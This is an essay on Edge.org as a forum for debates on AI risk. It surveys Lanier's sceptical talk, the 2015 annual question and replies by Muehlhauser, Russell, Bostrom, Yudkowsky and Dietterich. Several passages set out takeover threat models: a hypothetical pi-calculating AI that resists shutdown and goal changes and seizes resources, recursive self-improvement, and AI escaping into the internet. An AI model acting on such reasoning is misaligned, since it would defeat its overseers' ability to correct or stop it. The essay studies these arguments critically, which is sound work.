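# Edge.org as a venue for debates about AI and its risks

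## What Edge was and how its debates were run

Edge.org is a website of talks, short essays and comments by scientists and other intellectuals. The American literary agent John Brockman edits and publishes it through a nonprofit, the Edge Foundation. Brockman represents scientists who write for the general public, and his clients have included the biologist Richard Dawkins, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel Prize in economics. From the late 1990s until 2019 he used the site, along with dinners, classes and conferences, to get researchers, writers and technology founders debating. Artificial intelligence was a topic from the beginning, and it was his main project in Edge's last active years.

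Edge's contributors disagreed about whether anyone would build a superintelligence, meaning a machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. They also disagreed about whether a superintelligence would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### From the Reality Club to a website

Brockman came to science through the New York art world. In an essay on Edge's *Special Events* (2019) page, he recalls that the composer John Cage, at one of a series of dinners he gave in 1965, handed him a copy of *Cybernetics* by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had founded the study of automatic, self-regulating control. Soon afterwards, a Harvard biophysicist invited Brockman to bring some artists to Cambridge to meet Wiener's old colleagues. Brockman calls the visit "an informed failure", but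 he saw his first computer there, behind glass, with technicians in scarves and gloves feeding it punch cards.

His method came from another artist, James Lee Byars. In 1971 Byars planned to lock the world's hundred most brilliant minds in a room and have them ask each other the questions they were asking themselves. He telephoned all hundred to ask what those questions were, and seventy hung up. Edge tells this story as its origin and still uses Byars's plan as its motto.

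Brockman's Reality Club met from 1981 to 1996 in Chinese restaurants, artists' lofts, investment banks and living rooms, mostly in New York. Members presented their work expecting the others to challenge it, and by Edge's account the talk was sometimes impolite but never ad hominem. The introduction to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) dates the first meetings to 1980 instead and describes two charter members discussing AI there: the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov and Pamela McCorduck, the author of a history of the field.

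The dates of the move online don't quite agree either. According to a notice reprinted in Edge (1998), the foundation started in 1988 as an offshoot of the club. Edge gives 1996 as the year the website launched, but a press report collected in Edge (1998) says Brockman started it "a year ago", which would make it 1997. The site took over as the in-person meetings wound down.

Brockman called the people he was gathering the "third culture". The phrase plays on the complaint of the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow that scientists and literary intellectuals formed two cultures that did not talk to each other. Brockman argued in a 1991 essay and a 1995 book that scientists no longer need literary intellectuals, because scientists address the public directly and have taken over the literary intellectuals' role. This theory suits his business, since he sells scientists' books. It is also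 relevant to how Edge handled AI, because Edge chose contributors "whose creative work has expanded our notion of who and what we are" and did not require expertise in the subject under discussion. A geneticist or a novelist therefore had as good a claim to an opinion on thinking machines as someone who built them.

### Talks and the threads beneath them

The site's basic unit was the talk: a contributor spoke, and Edge published the recording and a transcript under an introduction by Brockman. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, gave one of the most argued-over. Jaron Lanier is a computer scientist and musician, and his thesis was that the fear of machines taking over rests on a kind of religious thinking. According to Brockman's introduction, Lanier dropped in on him one weekend in San Francisco with the recent warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking on his mind, and "talked, uninterrupted,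 for an hour". (The published recording runs just under forty minutes.)

An hour without interruption suits some arguments better than others. Lanier could move from engineering to economics without anyone stopping him early on to ask for a definition, as somebody presumably would have in the old Reality Club.

Brockman presented the other side in the introduction. He reminded readers of the astronomer Martin Rees's book *Our Final Hour*, a 2000 article in which the software engineer Bill Joy warned that new technologies endangered the human species, and *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's then new book on what happens when machines surpass people. He took no side himself, but a visitor who read from the top would read about the worry as a serious position with a history before reading the man who thought it was a myth.

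The challenge that the club had promised came after the talk, in written comments that Edge published with it and for which it kept the name "Reality Club". The public could not contribute. Brockman asked the "Edgies", his existing contributors, for up to 500 words "on, but not limited to, Lanier's piece". Lanier's page lists eighteen people who replied. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had spent their careers in AI. Most of the others came from different fields, and they included a geneticist, several physicists, an economist and a recording artist.

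Five hundred words left room for one good objection and an example, but not for a technical argument. The words "not limited to" in the invitation also allowed contributors to present their own views without addressing Lanier's. The invitation did not provide for a second round in which Lanier and his critics could answer each other. The threads therefore show how many different objections a claim attracts, but give little evidence of which ones survive a reply.

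Edge sometimes published head-to-head debates. In April 2005 the Harvard psychologists Steven Pinker and Elizabeth Spelke debated the science of sex differences at the university, presenting slides and evidence, and Edge put the whole exchange online. Edge's list of its master classes, seminars and events includes no such debate on AI.

### The annual question

Each year from 1998 to 2018, Brockman sent all his contributors a single question and published the short essays he received. For 2015 he asked, "What do you think about machines that think?"

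A long prompt came with it, in which Brockman claimed that the philosophical disputes of the 1980s about whether a computer can "really" think had given way to the question of how to deal with the AI that many people argued already existed. He mentioned Bostrom's superintelligence, existential risks, Rees's final hour and Hawking's remark that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He then asked whether AIs would want civil rights, whether they have feelings, what sort of government they would choose for us, and whether their society would be ours as well. He finished by telling everyone to grow up, leave out the science fiction and the films, and give Alan Turing a well-earned rest.

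The prompt contained at least four questions, and contributors answered different ones. In the press clippings that Edge collected under the prompt, the psychologist Alison Gopnik doubted that "can machines think?" was the right question and wondered whether they could learn as well as a three-year-old. Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, wrote less about how likely thinking machines were than about how society should respond to them. Tania Lombrozo, another psychologist, argued about what should count as thinking. The physicist Haim Harari said he worried more about people who think like machines. An essay on the definition of thinking can't be counted as a vote on whether AI is dangerous, so any tally of opinion on that point would have to leave out a good part of the collection.

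By Edge's count, the collection had 186 responses and 131,500 words, or about 700 words each. Bostrom, Russell, Pinker and Brooks sent essays, and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind sent a joint one. The musician Brian Eno and the novelist Douglas Coupland also contributed.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who wrote one of the essays warning of danger, said in a note that January that the contributors "did not see the other responses before submitting" (Omohundro, 2015, *Edge Essay*). Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist and former client of Brockman's, describes how Brockman emailed the question to contributors in an essay about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, whose money helped pay for Edge (Rushkoff, 2026, *My Dinner with Jeffrey*). Rushkoff writes that the question went first to perhaps thirty people, with the famous names visible in the copy line, and that nobody was expected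 to reply to all. He thinks the names were visible so that everyone could see what company they were in.

Rushkoff is writing from memory, and the questions he cites come from other years. He also mentions thirty people, then refers to "the other fifty names" a few lines later. Still, the two accounts are consistent. A contributor might know who else Brockman had asked, but not what any of them had said. One advantage is that where two of the 2015 essays agree, neither author was copying the other. The drawback is that contributors to the best-known document of Edge's AI debate don't answer one another, so readers had to compare the essays themselves.

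Many of those readers saw only a few of the answers. *El Mundo* in Madrid printed a selection that featured Bostrom, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the physicist Frank Wilczek and Pinker. *La Nación* in Buenos Aires chose six writers, of whom only Pinker was also in *El Mundo*'s selection, and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in Munich ran a third selection over three days. The full set of answers then became a book, as was usual for Edge's questions.

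### Master classes and early meetings

In the master classes, by contrast, one or a few teachers taught a small audience at length. Kahneman gave the first in Napa, California, in July 2007, speaking for nine hours about how people think and judge. Later classes covered behavioural economics in 2008, synthetic genomics in 2009 and the science of human nature in 2011. In 2015 the psychologist Philip Tetlock taught forecasting in five sessions, which Edge published as eight and a half hours of video and a 61,000-word transcript.

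None of the sessions was about AI. Even Danny Hillis, a pioneer of parallel computing, spoke about cancer at his session in 2010. The only connection to AI was through people in the audience. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came to hear Kahneman in 2007, Musk came in 2008 and 2009, and Brooks and the head of a Microsoft research division listened to Tetlock. How much the sessions influenced their later views on AI is unknown.

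The subject did come up at Edge's smaller meetings at Eastover Farm in Bethlehem, Connecticut. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, joined Brooks and Dennett there in 1998 to discuss consciousness, and returned for a 2002 meeting that included the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Lanier was among the guests at a 2001 meeting on computation. The physicist Seth Lloyd had recently proposed on Edge that one can understand everything worth understanding about a complex system by asking how it processes information. Several guests had come to debate this with him, but at the last moment he could not attend. According to Edge, the guests could not agree on what computation is.

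Edge usually had about 60,000 visitors a month at that time. After a *New York Times* article on Lloyd's ideas in June 2002, it reported more than half a million visits in a week.

### Dinners, and the road to Possible Minds

Brockman also gave dinners, including an annual one that Edge billed as the "billionaires' dinner". Edge (2007) and Edge (2008), which cover the dinner, are mostly photographs of named guests, such as Brin beside Hillis, Pinker beside the planetary scientist Carolyn Porco, and Page beside the founder of eBay. The novelist Bruce Sterling called it "some kind of virtual-intellectual conspiracy-in-restraint-of-trade", and Edge printed the line at the top of the page.

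Very little of the table talk was written down, so accounts of it come from guests. Rushkoff describes a party in the mid-1990s at which he objected to Dawkins's view of people as carriers of memes, units of culture that spread by copying. Dawkins called the objection wishful thinking, and Rushkoff, a newcomer, was too insecure to press it. Andrian Kreye, an editor at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, gives a happier account of an AI dinner in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in early 2019. In his report, which Edge republished, Brockman moves around the room like "a social alchemist", moving people between groups to start new conversations. Kreye was not a neutral observer, since he had been coming to Edge events for over a decade and his newspaper was about to print Brockman's AI essays. But even he compares the evening to a reunion, "hugs and gossip included", which suggests there was little hard argument.

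The Cambridge dinner came late in a series. In April 2016 Brockman held a dinner on AI in London with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the physicist David Deutsch, and in September he followed it with a larger discussion in Washington, Connecticut. That spring he had finally read Wiener's second book on cybernetics, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and was shocked by how well its warnings about the commercial exploitation of the new machines fitted the present. He wrote that he wanted to challenge "the prevailing digital AI narrative". The project therefore had a slant from the start, one that didn't quite match either camp's. Brockman took the warnings of Bostrom and Musk seriously enough to ask whether people could control a self-improving AI, but he was at least as troubled by the companies that owned the technology.

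The series led to a two-and-a-half-day conference in Morris, Connecticut, in September 2018. Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference* presents the fifteen talks, each with a discussion, in more than ten hours of recordings and a 77,500-word transcript. The conference was closer to the old Reality Club than Edge's other AI formats were, because the speakers sat in front of the people who would question them.

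The conference had fifteen speakers. Brooks asked whether the habit of treating brains as computers had led research into a dead end. Tom Griffiths, who studies human and machine learning, discussed how a superintelligent system could work out what people want, given that people often fail to get it. The philosopher David Chalmers asked whether any intelligent system must come to think of itself as having a mind. The novelist Ian McEwan, an art historian and a historian of science also gave talks. Edge thanks about fifty people for taking part in the earlier dinners and meetings, including Bostrom, Russell, Rees and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had all argued in public that advanced AI could be catastrophic. None of these four spoke at the conference, which was mostly about what a mind is and gave much less time to the danger of AI than the guest list of the dinners would suggest.

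Kahneman could not come and sent a paragraph instead. He wrote that he was puzzled by how often people said what AI "is" and "cannot do", when the new AI was less than ten years old and such statements were out of date almost as soon as people made them.

In 2019 Penguin Press published *Possible Minds: Twenty-Five Ways of Looking at AI*, an anthology edited by Brockman that starts from Wiener's warnings. Contributors include Russell, Pinker, Dennett and Gopnik. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* ran adapted essays from the book through much of that year.

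Public events accompanied the book. At *Possible Minds*, a seminar at the SFJAZZ Center in San Francisco on 25 February, Brockman interviewed Brooks, Gopnik and Russell on stage, and then the writer Kevin Kelly ran a discussion (Brockman, 2019). At the Brattle Theatre in Cambridge, before the dinner that Kreye attended, each speaker had five minutes.

### The site today

Brockman posed his last annual question in 2018, asking for "the last question". The newest entry on Edge's special events page, for the Morris conference, is dated April 2019. In *Dangerous Ideas*, a post on a long-running blog about the mind, Deric Bownds (2025) observes that Brockman's circle "has largely dispersed", though many of the names remain prominent. Bownds had linked to the answers to the 2006 question when they were new, and the same link now leads to the book's page on Amazon.

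The site is still online as an archive. A page of Edge's *Ask a SciFoo Question?* printed on 28 July 2026 has a notice that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, hosts the website "in perpetuity". Another page, served on 22 May 2026, has the same layout but no such notice, so the arrangement probably began in early summer 2026.

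## The case that fear of machine takeover is misplaced

The best-known sceptics on Edge accepted that machines might one day match people, but doubted that such machines would seize power, or that the AI of 2014 was a step towards it. Pinker (2015) held in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that a machine could in principle exceed the powers of the human mind. Lanier expected humanlike machines by about 2100, according to Rick Searle's sympathetic commentary on his talk (Utopia or Dystopia blog, November 2014).

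"The Myth of AI" and the comments beneath it became a reference point for this position. The Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, cited them in an overview of AI risk as "broadly representative" of the arguments it had seen for not worrying, according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) selection from the 2015 essays. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies how to keep superhuman AI safe, disagreed with this position. Luke Muehlhauser, its director at the time, answered the thread within days in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*.

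### Lanier's useful technology and harmful story

Lanier said that AI would probably threaten people less if it were real. He meant that the term covers both a collection of techniques and a story in which machines come to life, surpass their makers and take over. He objected only to the story. Google had entered face recognition by buying a company where he had been chief scientist, and he thought it would be ridiculous to tell anyone not to study the techniques. In his view, enthusiasts and alarmists both believed the story and disagreed only about whether that future would be good.

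Lanier compared the story of machine takeover to a religion. It has an all-powerful being to fear and perhaps to influence, something like a priesthood, and an end of days, which believers call the singularity. People have built pyramids for a god when the work really served an elite, and he thought the owners of the biggest computers now profited in the same way from work supposedly done for the AI.

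A prediction can resemble a religious one and still be correct, so the comparison can't show that a takeover won't happen. Lanier spent most of the talk on the damage he thought the story was already doing. One kind is the "AI winter", when overpromising leads to disappointment and then to lost funding and ruined careers. Another is gullibility, which he illustrated with Netflix. He said the company had few films to stream, and its recommendations distracted customers from the small selection. People accepted the suggestions as intelligent because they had nothing to compare them with.

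The companies couldn't easily check either. A recommendation system learns from people's choices, but those people have been choosing from what the system recommended. To separate taste from influence, its designers would need to observe people it had never influenced, and Lanier thought such systems were already too widespread for that. He expected the result to be "mass incompetence", not a murderous computer network like the one in the *Terminator* films.

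His most serious charge concerned money, and his example was translation. For about three decades, AI researchers looked without success for a compact algorithm that could turn two dictionaries into a translator. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere instead collected a huge number of human translations and had the computer match new documents against them phrase by phrase. Because news and slang change, the services need fresh examples every day. They take these from millions of translators without their knowledge and without paying them, while the translators' income and job prospects get worse.

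Lanier insisted that translators differed from buggy-whip makers, who lost their trade because nobody needed buggy whips any more. Machine translation services still need human translators, but the picture of a freestanding artificial mind makes it easy to forget them. Searle makes a similar point, describing the intelligence in these products as human intelligence that has "disappeared from the books".

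Lanier disagreed with the usual answer that translators, like everyone else, get enough in return through free and cheap services. He objected that nobody can save up such benefits. A musician who lives from gig to gig earns nothing on the day a child is ill, and Lanier saw employment, savings and property as civilisation's remedies for that problem.

Muehlhauser did not answer the economic argument, and his position didn't require him to, because a machine can endanger everyone decades from now even if companies underpay translators today. The argument is relevant to takeover in one respect. A system that needs a daily supply of human work can't get rid of the humans and keep running, but this protects people only as long as the system needs their work.

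Lanier addressed machine takeover late in the talk, with a thought experiment about a cheap drone that anyone could 3-D print and send to kill someone. In one version, teenagers or terrorists release swarms of these drones. In the other, an AI takes control of the printers and does the same. Because the harm is identical, Lanier placed the danger in the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. Keeping killer drones from spreading would protect a society from both attacks, but if it worried only about AI, people could still carry out the first. He suspected that people in technology preferred the AI story because controlling the drones would require politics.

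This is good policy advice that doesn't depend on a forecast about AI, but it is weaker as an argument against the fear of AI. Muehlhauser objected in a footnote that by the same reasoning humans would rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence. Lanier's example works because he keeps the attack the same and changes only the attacker. A cleverer attacker might find other weapons or persuade people to act for it, and controls on one device wouldn't stop it. Lanier also said that no existing algorithm was good enough to run the drones, but he was writing in 2014.

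### The earlier round with Kurzweil

Lanier had started a similar argument on Edge fourteen years earlier. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he used the name "cybernetic totalism" for a set of beliefs he found among his colleagues, such as that people are no more than patterns of information and that computers would soon overwhelm them, perhaps around 2020.

His main objection then was technical. He took Moore's law to mean that computers get roughly twice as fast for the same money every year and a half or so. He saw no such progress in software, which he called brittle because it breaks before it bends. A program that had indexed the files on his laptop in about an hour ten years earlier ran overnight on his much faster laptop in 2000. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, and making a problem twice as large usually more than doubles the work. He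 foresaw "a planet of helpdesks" and joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from the robots.

Unlike the 2014 thread, that one had a second round. Lanier replied to his critics and added a *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, which asked whether Kurzweil's exponential trends were real or came from connecting hand-picked milestones. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of being too close to today's difficulties to see where a field is going. He recalled that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome scoffed at a plan to finish it in fifteen years.

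Kurzweil also gave figures for software. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and by 2001 a far more accurate one with 100,000 words cost $50. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, slower than hardware but still exponential. He proposed to create the software of intelligence by copying the brain, region by region. He expected $1,000 to buy enough computing power for that by 2020, and the software to follow around 2030.

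The speech figures are a fair answer to the claim that software doesn't improve, but they don't show that intelligence in general improves along a curve. Lanier returned to this problem in 2014, arguing that an accelerating traveller still can't say when he will arrive if he doesn't know how far away his destination is.

The two men argued about whether superior machines would come but barely discussed what the machines would do. Kurzweil expected new dangers but thought the development good on balance. Contributors to the 2014 thread introduced the question of motives.

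### Moore's law and the timetable

Lee Smolin, a theoretical physicist who had also commented in 2000, wrote in 2014 that people who worried about AI seemed to offer only "a prediction based on Moore's law". Kurzweil had indeed relied on exponential trends on the same website, but Muehlhauser replied that neither MIRI nor Bostrom argued that way. He wrote that some parts of AI had progressed quickly and others had not, and that for most of them nobody had enough data to plot a trend.

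He cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, assuming that nothing badly disrupted science. Muehlhauser and Bostrom would put more of the probability on later years. They wanted safety research to begin early because they expected it to be harder than managing climate change and to need decades of preparation.

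MIRI and the sceptics largely agreed on this point. In a comment he also posted on his site, The Technium, as *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, Kelly said he had asked AI researchers whether performance was improving exponentially. They could show him exponential growth in inputs such as processors and data, but not in intelligence, for which no scale existed. Kelly concluded that people would have decades to correct whatever went wrong. Muehlhauser also thought there were probably decades left, but he wanted people to start work at once because he believed they would need all that time.

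### Why a machine might want power

In his comment, Pinker wrote that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal and doesn't supply the goal itself. Despots want to dominate because natural selection shaped the brains of a particular primate, and nobody has to build that desire into a machine. In his 2015 essay he added that people predicting doom rarely imagined an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), a notice of a magazine-style warning about AI, still features Pinker's passage.

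Muehlhauser accepted most of this. He was glad that Pinker agreed with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence and goals vary independently. He also agreed that imagining a megalomaniac robot means projecting human feelings onto a machine. But he worried that a machine without any such feelings would still have reasons to take over.

His example is a machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. The digits never end, so there are always more to calculate. The total is the machine's speed multiplied by its running time, and it has a reason to increase both even if it hates no one. It can calculate faster by improving its own design or getting more computers, and if it is powerful enough, it does best by turning all available resources into computers. It can run longer by removing whatever might stop it. Humans might, because they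 can make nuclear bombs and other powerful AIs. Giving the machine a different goal would stop the counting just as pulling the plug would, so it has a reason to prevent that as well.

Most of the reasoning still applies if the goal is something other than pi. More resources and greater ability help with almost any goal, and an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps that goal. Bostrom calls these aims convergent instrumental goals. They are instrumental because the agent pursues them as a means to something else, and convergent because agents with very different final goals would all have reason to adopt them.

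This also answers Kelly, who had asked what advantage an AI could gain from making itself unalterable. Kelly saw that as only one of many possibilities, and suggested that an AI might equally decide to let anyone change it, or to merge with human will. Muehlhauser thought an AI was more likely to resist changes, since nearly every goal gives an agent a reason to protect that goal. He allowed that an agent might accept changes from someone it trusted to improve it better than it could itself, but he didn't think a superhuman AI would see humans that way. Kelly came close to the same answer when he observed in his own comment that evolution seems to have made human minds hard to reprogram, and that AIs might need similar protection.

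In his 2015 essay, Omohundro made the same case under the name "rational drives". He argued that most systems will meet their goals better if they prevent people from turning them off, gain computing power and money, and copy themselves. He added that they are likely to do this in harmful ways unless their designers carefully build in human values, so he was not predicting certain catastrophe.

Muehlhauser's reply refutes the claim that only a power-hungry machine would seek power, but it doesn't show that real machines will behave like the pi calculator, which has a single goal with no limit on it. He raised two of the obvious objections himself: designers might give the machine a goal it can achieve and then stop pursuing, and a very intelligent machine might realise that its makers had not meant it to kill them. He referred readers to a chapter of Bostrom's book for answers. Stuart Russell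 later posted a comment in the Edge thread supporting some of Muehlhauser's points.

### Whether people would stay in control

Pinker's 2015 essay addressed the worry that a machine might pursue one goal, such as getting energy, at the expense of another, such as human safety. He thought this could happen only if AI arrived faster than people could design precautions. Engineers had used common sense, not a new moral philosophy, to make table saws and food processors reasonably safe, and he argued that they would do the same for robots. Progress was slow, so there would be time to learn from each version, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

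Kelly shared this confidence. As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted, and if one did, they would change the algorithm. Muehlhauser offered a counterexample: the trading algorithms that nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital faster than any human could react. That was a costly malfunction and nothing like a bid for power, but it does show that people can be too late to stop a machine.

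In another of the 2015 essays, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich proposed a more specific precaution, limiting the resources that an automated designer can give to the systems it creates. He argued that a runaway cycle of self-improvement would require machines to experiment on the world, discover new ways to simplify hard problems, use those discoveries to design new computing systems, and give those systems the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He considered only the last step dangerous. Some people had objected that a devious system could persuade humans to give it more resources. Dietterich called that great science fiction and pointed out that engineers restrict the resources of new devices every day.

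This is probably the most useful reply to the pi example, because it accepts that a machine might seek resources and focuses on who would let it have them. Pinker's comparison with table saws is less convincing, because Muehlhauser's machine, unlike a table saw, has a goal that a safety guard could block, and so has a reason to get round the guard. Engineers can then rely on testing only if they first meet the problem in a machine too weak to succeed.

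The sceptics also disagreed about human attackers. Lanier assumed that teenagers or terrorists might release killer drones. Pinker thought an army of destructive robots would require an evil genius, a lot of luck, and accomplices who were loyal, competent and perfectly secretive, and he advised readers to worry about other things.

### Brooks and Norvig on what intelligence is

Two AI researchers used their 2015 essays to question the idea of a general, ever-growing intelligence. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) begins by discussing the words "think" and "intelligence", which Minsky had called suitcase words because people pack many meanings into them. They can refer to a single performance by a machine or to the much broader competence of a human, and Brooks thought that people were mistaking performance for competence.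 Someone who can say that a photograph shows a baby with a stuffed toy can also point to the baby and knows roughly how to pick it up. When a program produces the same label, people assume that it has the rest of the competence too.

The image programs of the time had only a rough, probabilistic idea of where in a picture a baby was. They could mistake a collage of baby parts for a baby, and they were useless for telling a robot where to hold the baby's bottle. Chess programs beat every human by searching through huge numbers of moves, but they could not explain a good move to a student. Brooks compared people who feared a runaway AI to someone who sees a more efficient car engine and expects a warp drive next.

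Brooks's warning about generalising from a single performance is sound, though machines have since acquired many of the abilities he said were missing. It doesn't answer Muehlhauser's argument, which is about what a machine would do once it was competent. Brooks also recounted that backpropagation, the learning method behind the image programs, took thirty years to develop into deep learning, and that many researchers along the way were sure it had no future. He admitted that nobody knew how long the next advances would take, so it is hard to be confident that they were far off.

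Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research and co-author with Russell of a leading AI textbook, objected to treating intelligence as "a monolithic superpower". In *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms*, Norvig (2015) noted that the smartest person is not always the most successful. He had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was pretty sure that a mind like his running a thousand times faster would not have found one either. Computer scientists also know of a wide class of problems that are impractical to solve, however clever the solver is.

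That is a good argument against a machine that can do anything, but a machine only needs to be better than people at the things that matter to defeat them. Brooks's chess programs, for example, win without working out every possible game.

Contributors to the 2015 collection could not reply to Brooks or Norvig, but Norvig conceded much of the other side's case unprompted. He agreed that people do not know how to build large AI systems safely, and that a system which pursues the best outcome will go wrong if its designers describe the wrong desires. He argued that this is true of complicated systems in general. He wrote that the framers of the US Constitution made such an error over slavery, and that correcting it took more than 600,000 lives. The example supports his case for not singling out AI, but it is a poor reason to expect that people will correct their mistakes without great harm.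 Norvig was most worried about unemployment and inequality if machines displaced workers within years, rather than over generations as in earlier industrial change.

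## The case that advanced AI is dangerous, and where the two sides part

Stuart Russell added his comment, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, to the 2014 thread after Muehlhauser had published his reply to the others. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Brooks had talked of centuries, and Russell answered that a discovery sometimes comes within hours of an expert calling it impossible.

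The story proves only that experts can be badly wrong, and Russell claimed no more than that. He wrote that nobody needs proof that AI will end the world, just a convincing argument that the chance is more than tiny. He granted that many arguments for worrying were unconvincing, especially those based on Moore's law or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. He thought many people in the thread had answered the weak arguments and ignored the better ones.

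### Getting what you asked for

AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reprints the core of Russell's own argument, which is about competence. AI researchers try to improve the quality of a machine's decisions, meaning how well the expected results score on a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. People write the rule and may get it wrong, because human values are very hard to define precisely. A capable enough machine will also try to keep running and gather resources, for the same reasons as Muehlhauser's pi calculator.

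The damage comes from what the rule leaves out. Suppose the machine can change n features of the world and the rule scores only k of them. Russell pointed out that the machine will often push the remaining features to extreme values, because doing so may slightly improve one that the rule does score. A machine that runs a farm to maximize the harvest, under a rule with no term for the river, will keep draining the river as long as more water produces more grain. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

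He thought regulating basic research was infeasible and misdirected. He wanted AI researchers to aim for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, instead of intelligence alone, and to treat this as ordinary engineering, the way fusion researchers treat containment.

It is hard to prove that an AI is aligned with human values when nobody can define those values. In his essay for the 2015 Edge question, Russell admitted that humans are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and that their values vary by region. He hoped that machines could learn from the huge record of what people have done and what others thought of it, and could share what they learned.

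In *Defining Intelligence*, an Edge talk, Russell (2017) said he had already seen in 1994 that there was a question of control. A gorilla, asked whether its ancestors should have produced humans, would probably say no. But gorillas didn't design humans, and he couldn't yet give a good explanation of why designers would lose control of their own machine. By 2017 his explanation was that the machine's objectives could be badly chosen, and he pointed out that Wiener had given the same warning in a 1960 paper. Arthur Samuel's program had learned draughts by playing against itself until it played better than he did, so the old reassurance that a machine can only do what its programmer tells it was plainly wrong. Wiener concluded that anyone who puts a purpose into a machine had better be sure it is the purpose they really want.

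Russell also qualified the Szilard story. He did not expect AI to jump from "never" to success overnight, because it needs more than one breakthrough. But physicists took only five or six years to get from Szilard's idea to a working chain reaction, and he thought that if superintelligence were that close, nobody would solve the control problem in time.

Part of the talk complicates the warning. Russell is proud of an argument from early in his career that no real machine can maximise utility. Even a chessboard is too complicated for a machine to do so, and he proposed that AI researchers instead look for the best program a finite machine can run. The farm machine above is a perfect maximiser, and real machines will fall short of it. The argument doesn't establish how far short, which matters a good deal.

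### The warnings of 2015

*A Difficult Topic* (Bostrom, 2015) was milder than readers of *Superintelligence* might expect. Bostrom wrote that machines were still very bad at thinking outside narrow domains, and that so little was known about when they would overtake people that any forecast should spread its probability over many dates. But he expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be quicker than the step to human level. He thought the result could be the best or the worst thing in human history, and that the control problem might have an easy solution.

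Bostrom's view is hard to prove wrong because it allows for any date and either outcome. But uncertainty is a fair reason for his modest request, which was to enlarge a tiny research field and recruit mathematicians and computer scientists into it before the nature of the problem became clear.

In *The Value Loading Problem*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) argued that the problem would be hard because a machine won't acquire good values just by becoming smarter. He started from the philosopher David Hume's observation that no description of how the world is tells you how it ought to be. A mind that prefers a galaxy full of happy and varied beings to a galaxy of paperclips has a step somewhere in its workings that ranks one above the other. A designer could reverse that step without changing the mind's knowledge or planning ability.

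Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine that learns values from pictures of happy, smiling people. At first it makes people smile, and its makers take this as confirmation that the method works. Then it becomes clever enough to invent molecular engineering and fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. The machine had learned the wrong lesson from the start, but no test on the weaker version could reveal this, because at that stage the right lesson would have led to the same behaviour.

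Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who now funds work on existential risk, asked for AI to be treated with the same care that Manhattan Project scientists took over the atomic bomb. Six months before the first nuclear test, they wrote a report, LA-602, on whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. In *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, Tallinn (2015) called the report the first piece of existential risk research. He conceded that AI is harder to analyse, since it can develop further technologies itself. This weakens the comparison, because the physicists had a definite reaction to calculate and AI researchers have nothing comparable.

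Dietterich gave the most exact description of what there is to fear, although he disliked the usual metaphor. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, mocked the idea that researchers are piling up "Smartonium" that will go off when there is enough of it. An explosion would need a particular kind of system that repeats four steps:

1. It runs experiments on the world, because pure reasoning extends knowledge only in special cases such as mathematics.
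2. It discovers new simplifying structures. For most interesting problems, as far as anyone knows, the cost of a solution grows exponentially with the size of the problem unless someone finds a shortcut.
3. It designs and builds new computing devices and algorithms that use those shortcuts.
4. It gives the new devices the autonomy and resources to go through the steps themselves.

Dietterich would restrict the fourth step, and in 2015 he knew of no system that had carried it out. He didn't count on the second step failing, because few engineers believe that the shortcuts have run out. He considered regulating the third step but thought the rules would be hard to enforce.

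In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, DeepMind's founders Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) said they had long argued that AI safety deserved serious thought. They disagreed with people who now expected human-level AI very soon. They thought it would take "a generation of talented researchers", which would give the field time to deal with the safety questions.

### Musk's vanished comment

In mid-November 2014, two months before that essay, a comment under Elon Musk's name appeared beneath Lanier's talk, citing DeepMind as his reason for alarm. It described progress in general AI as close to exponential and said that nobody without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind could have any idea how fast it was. It put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, "10 years at most". The comment added that the leading companies believed they could keep bad superintelligences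 from escaping into the internet, but that this remained to be seen.

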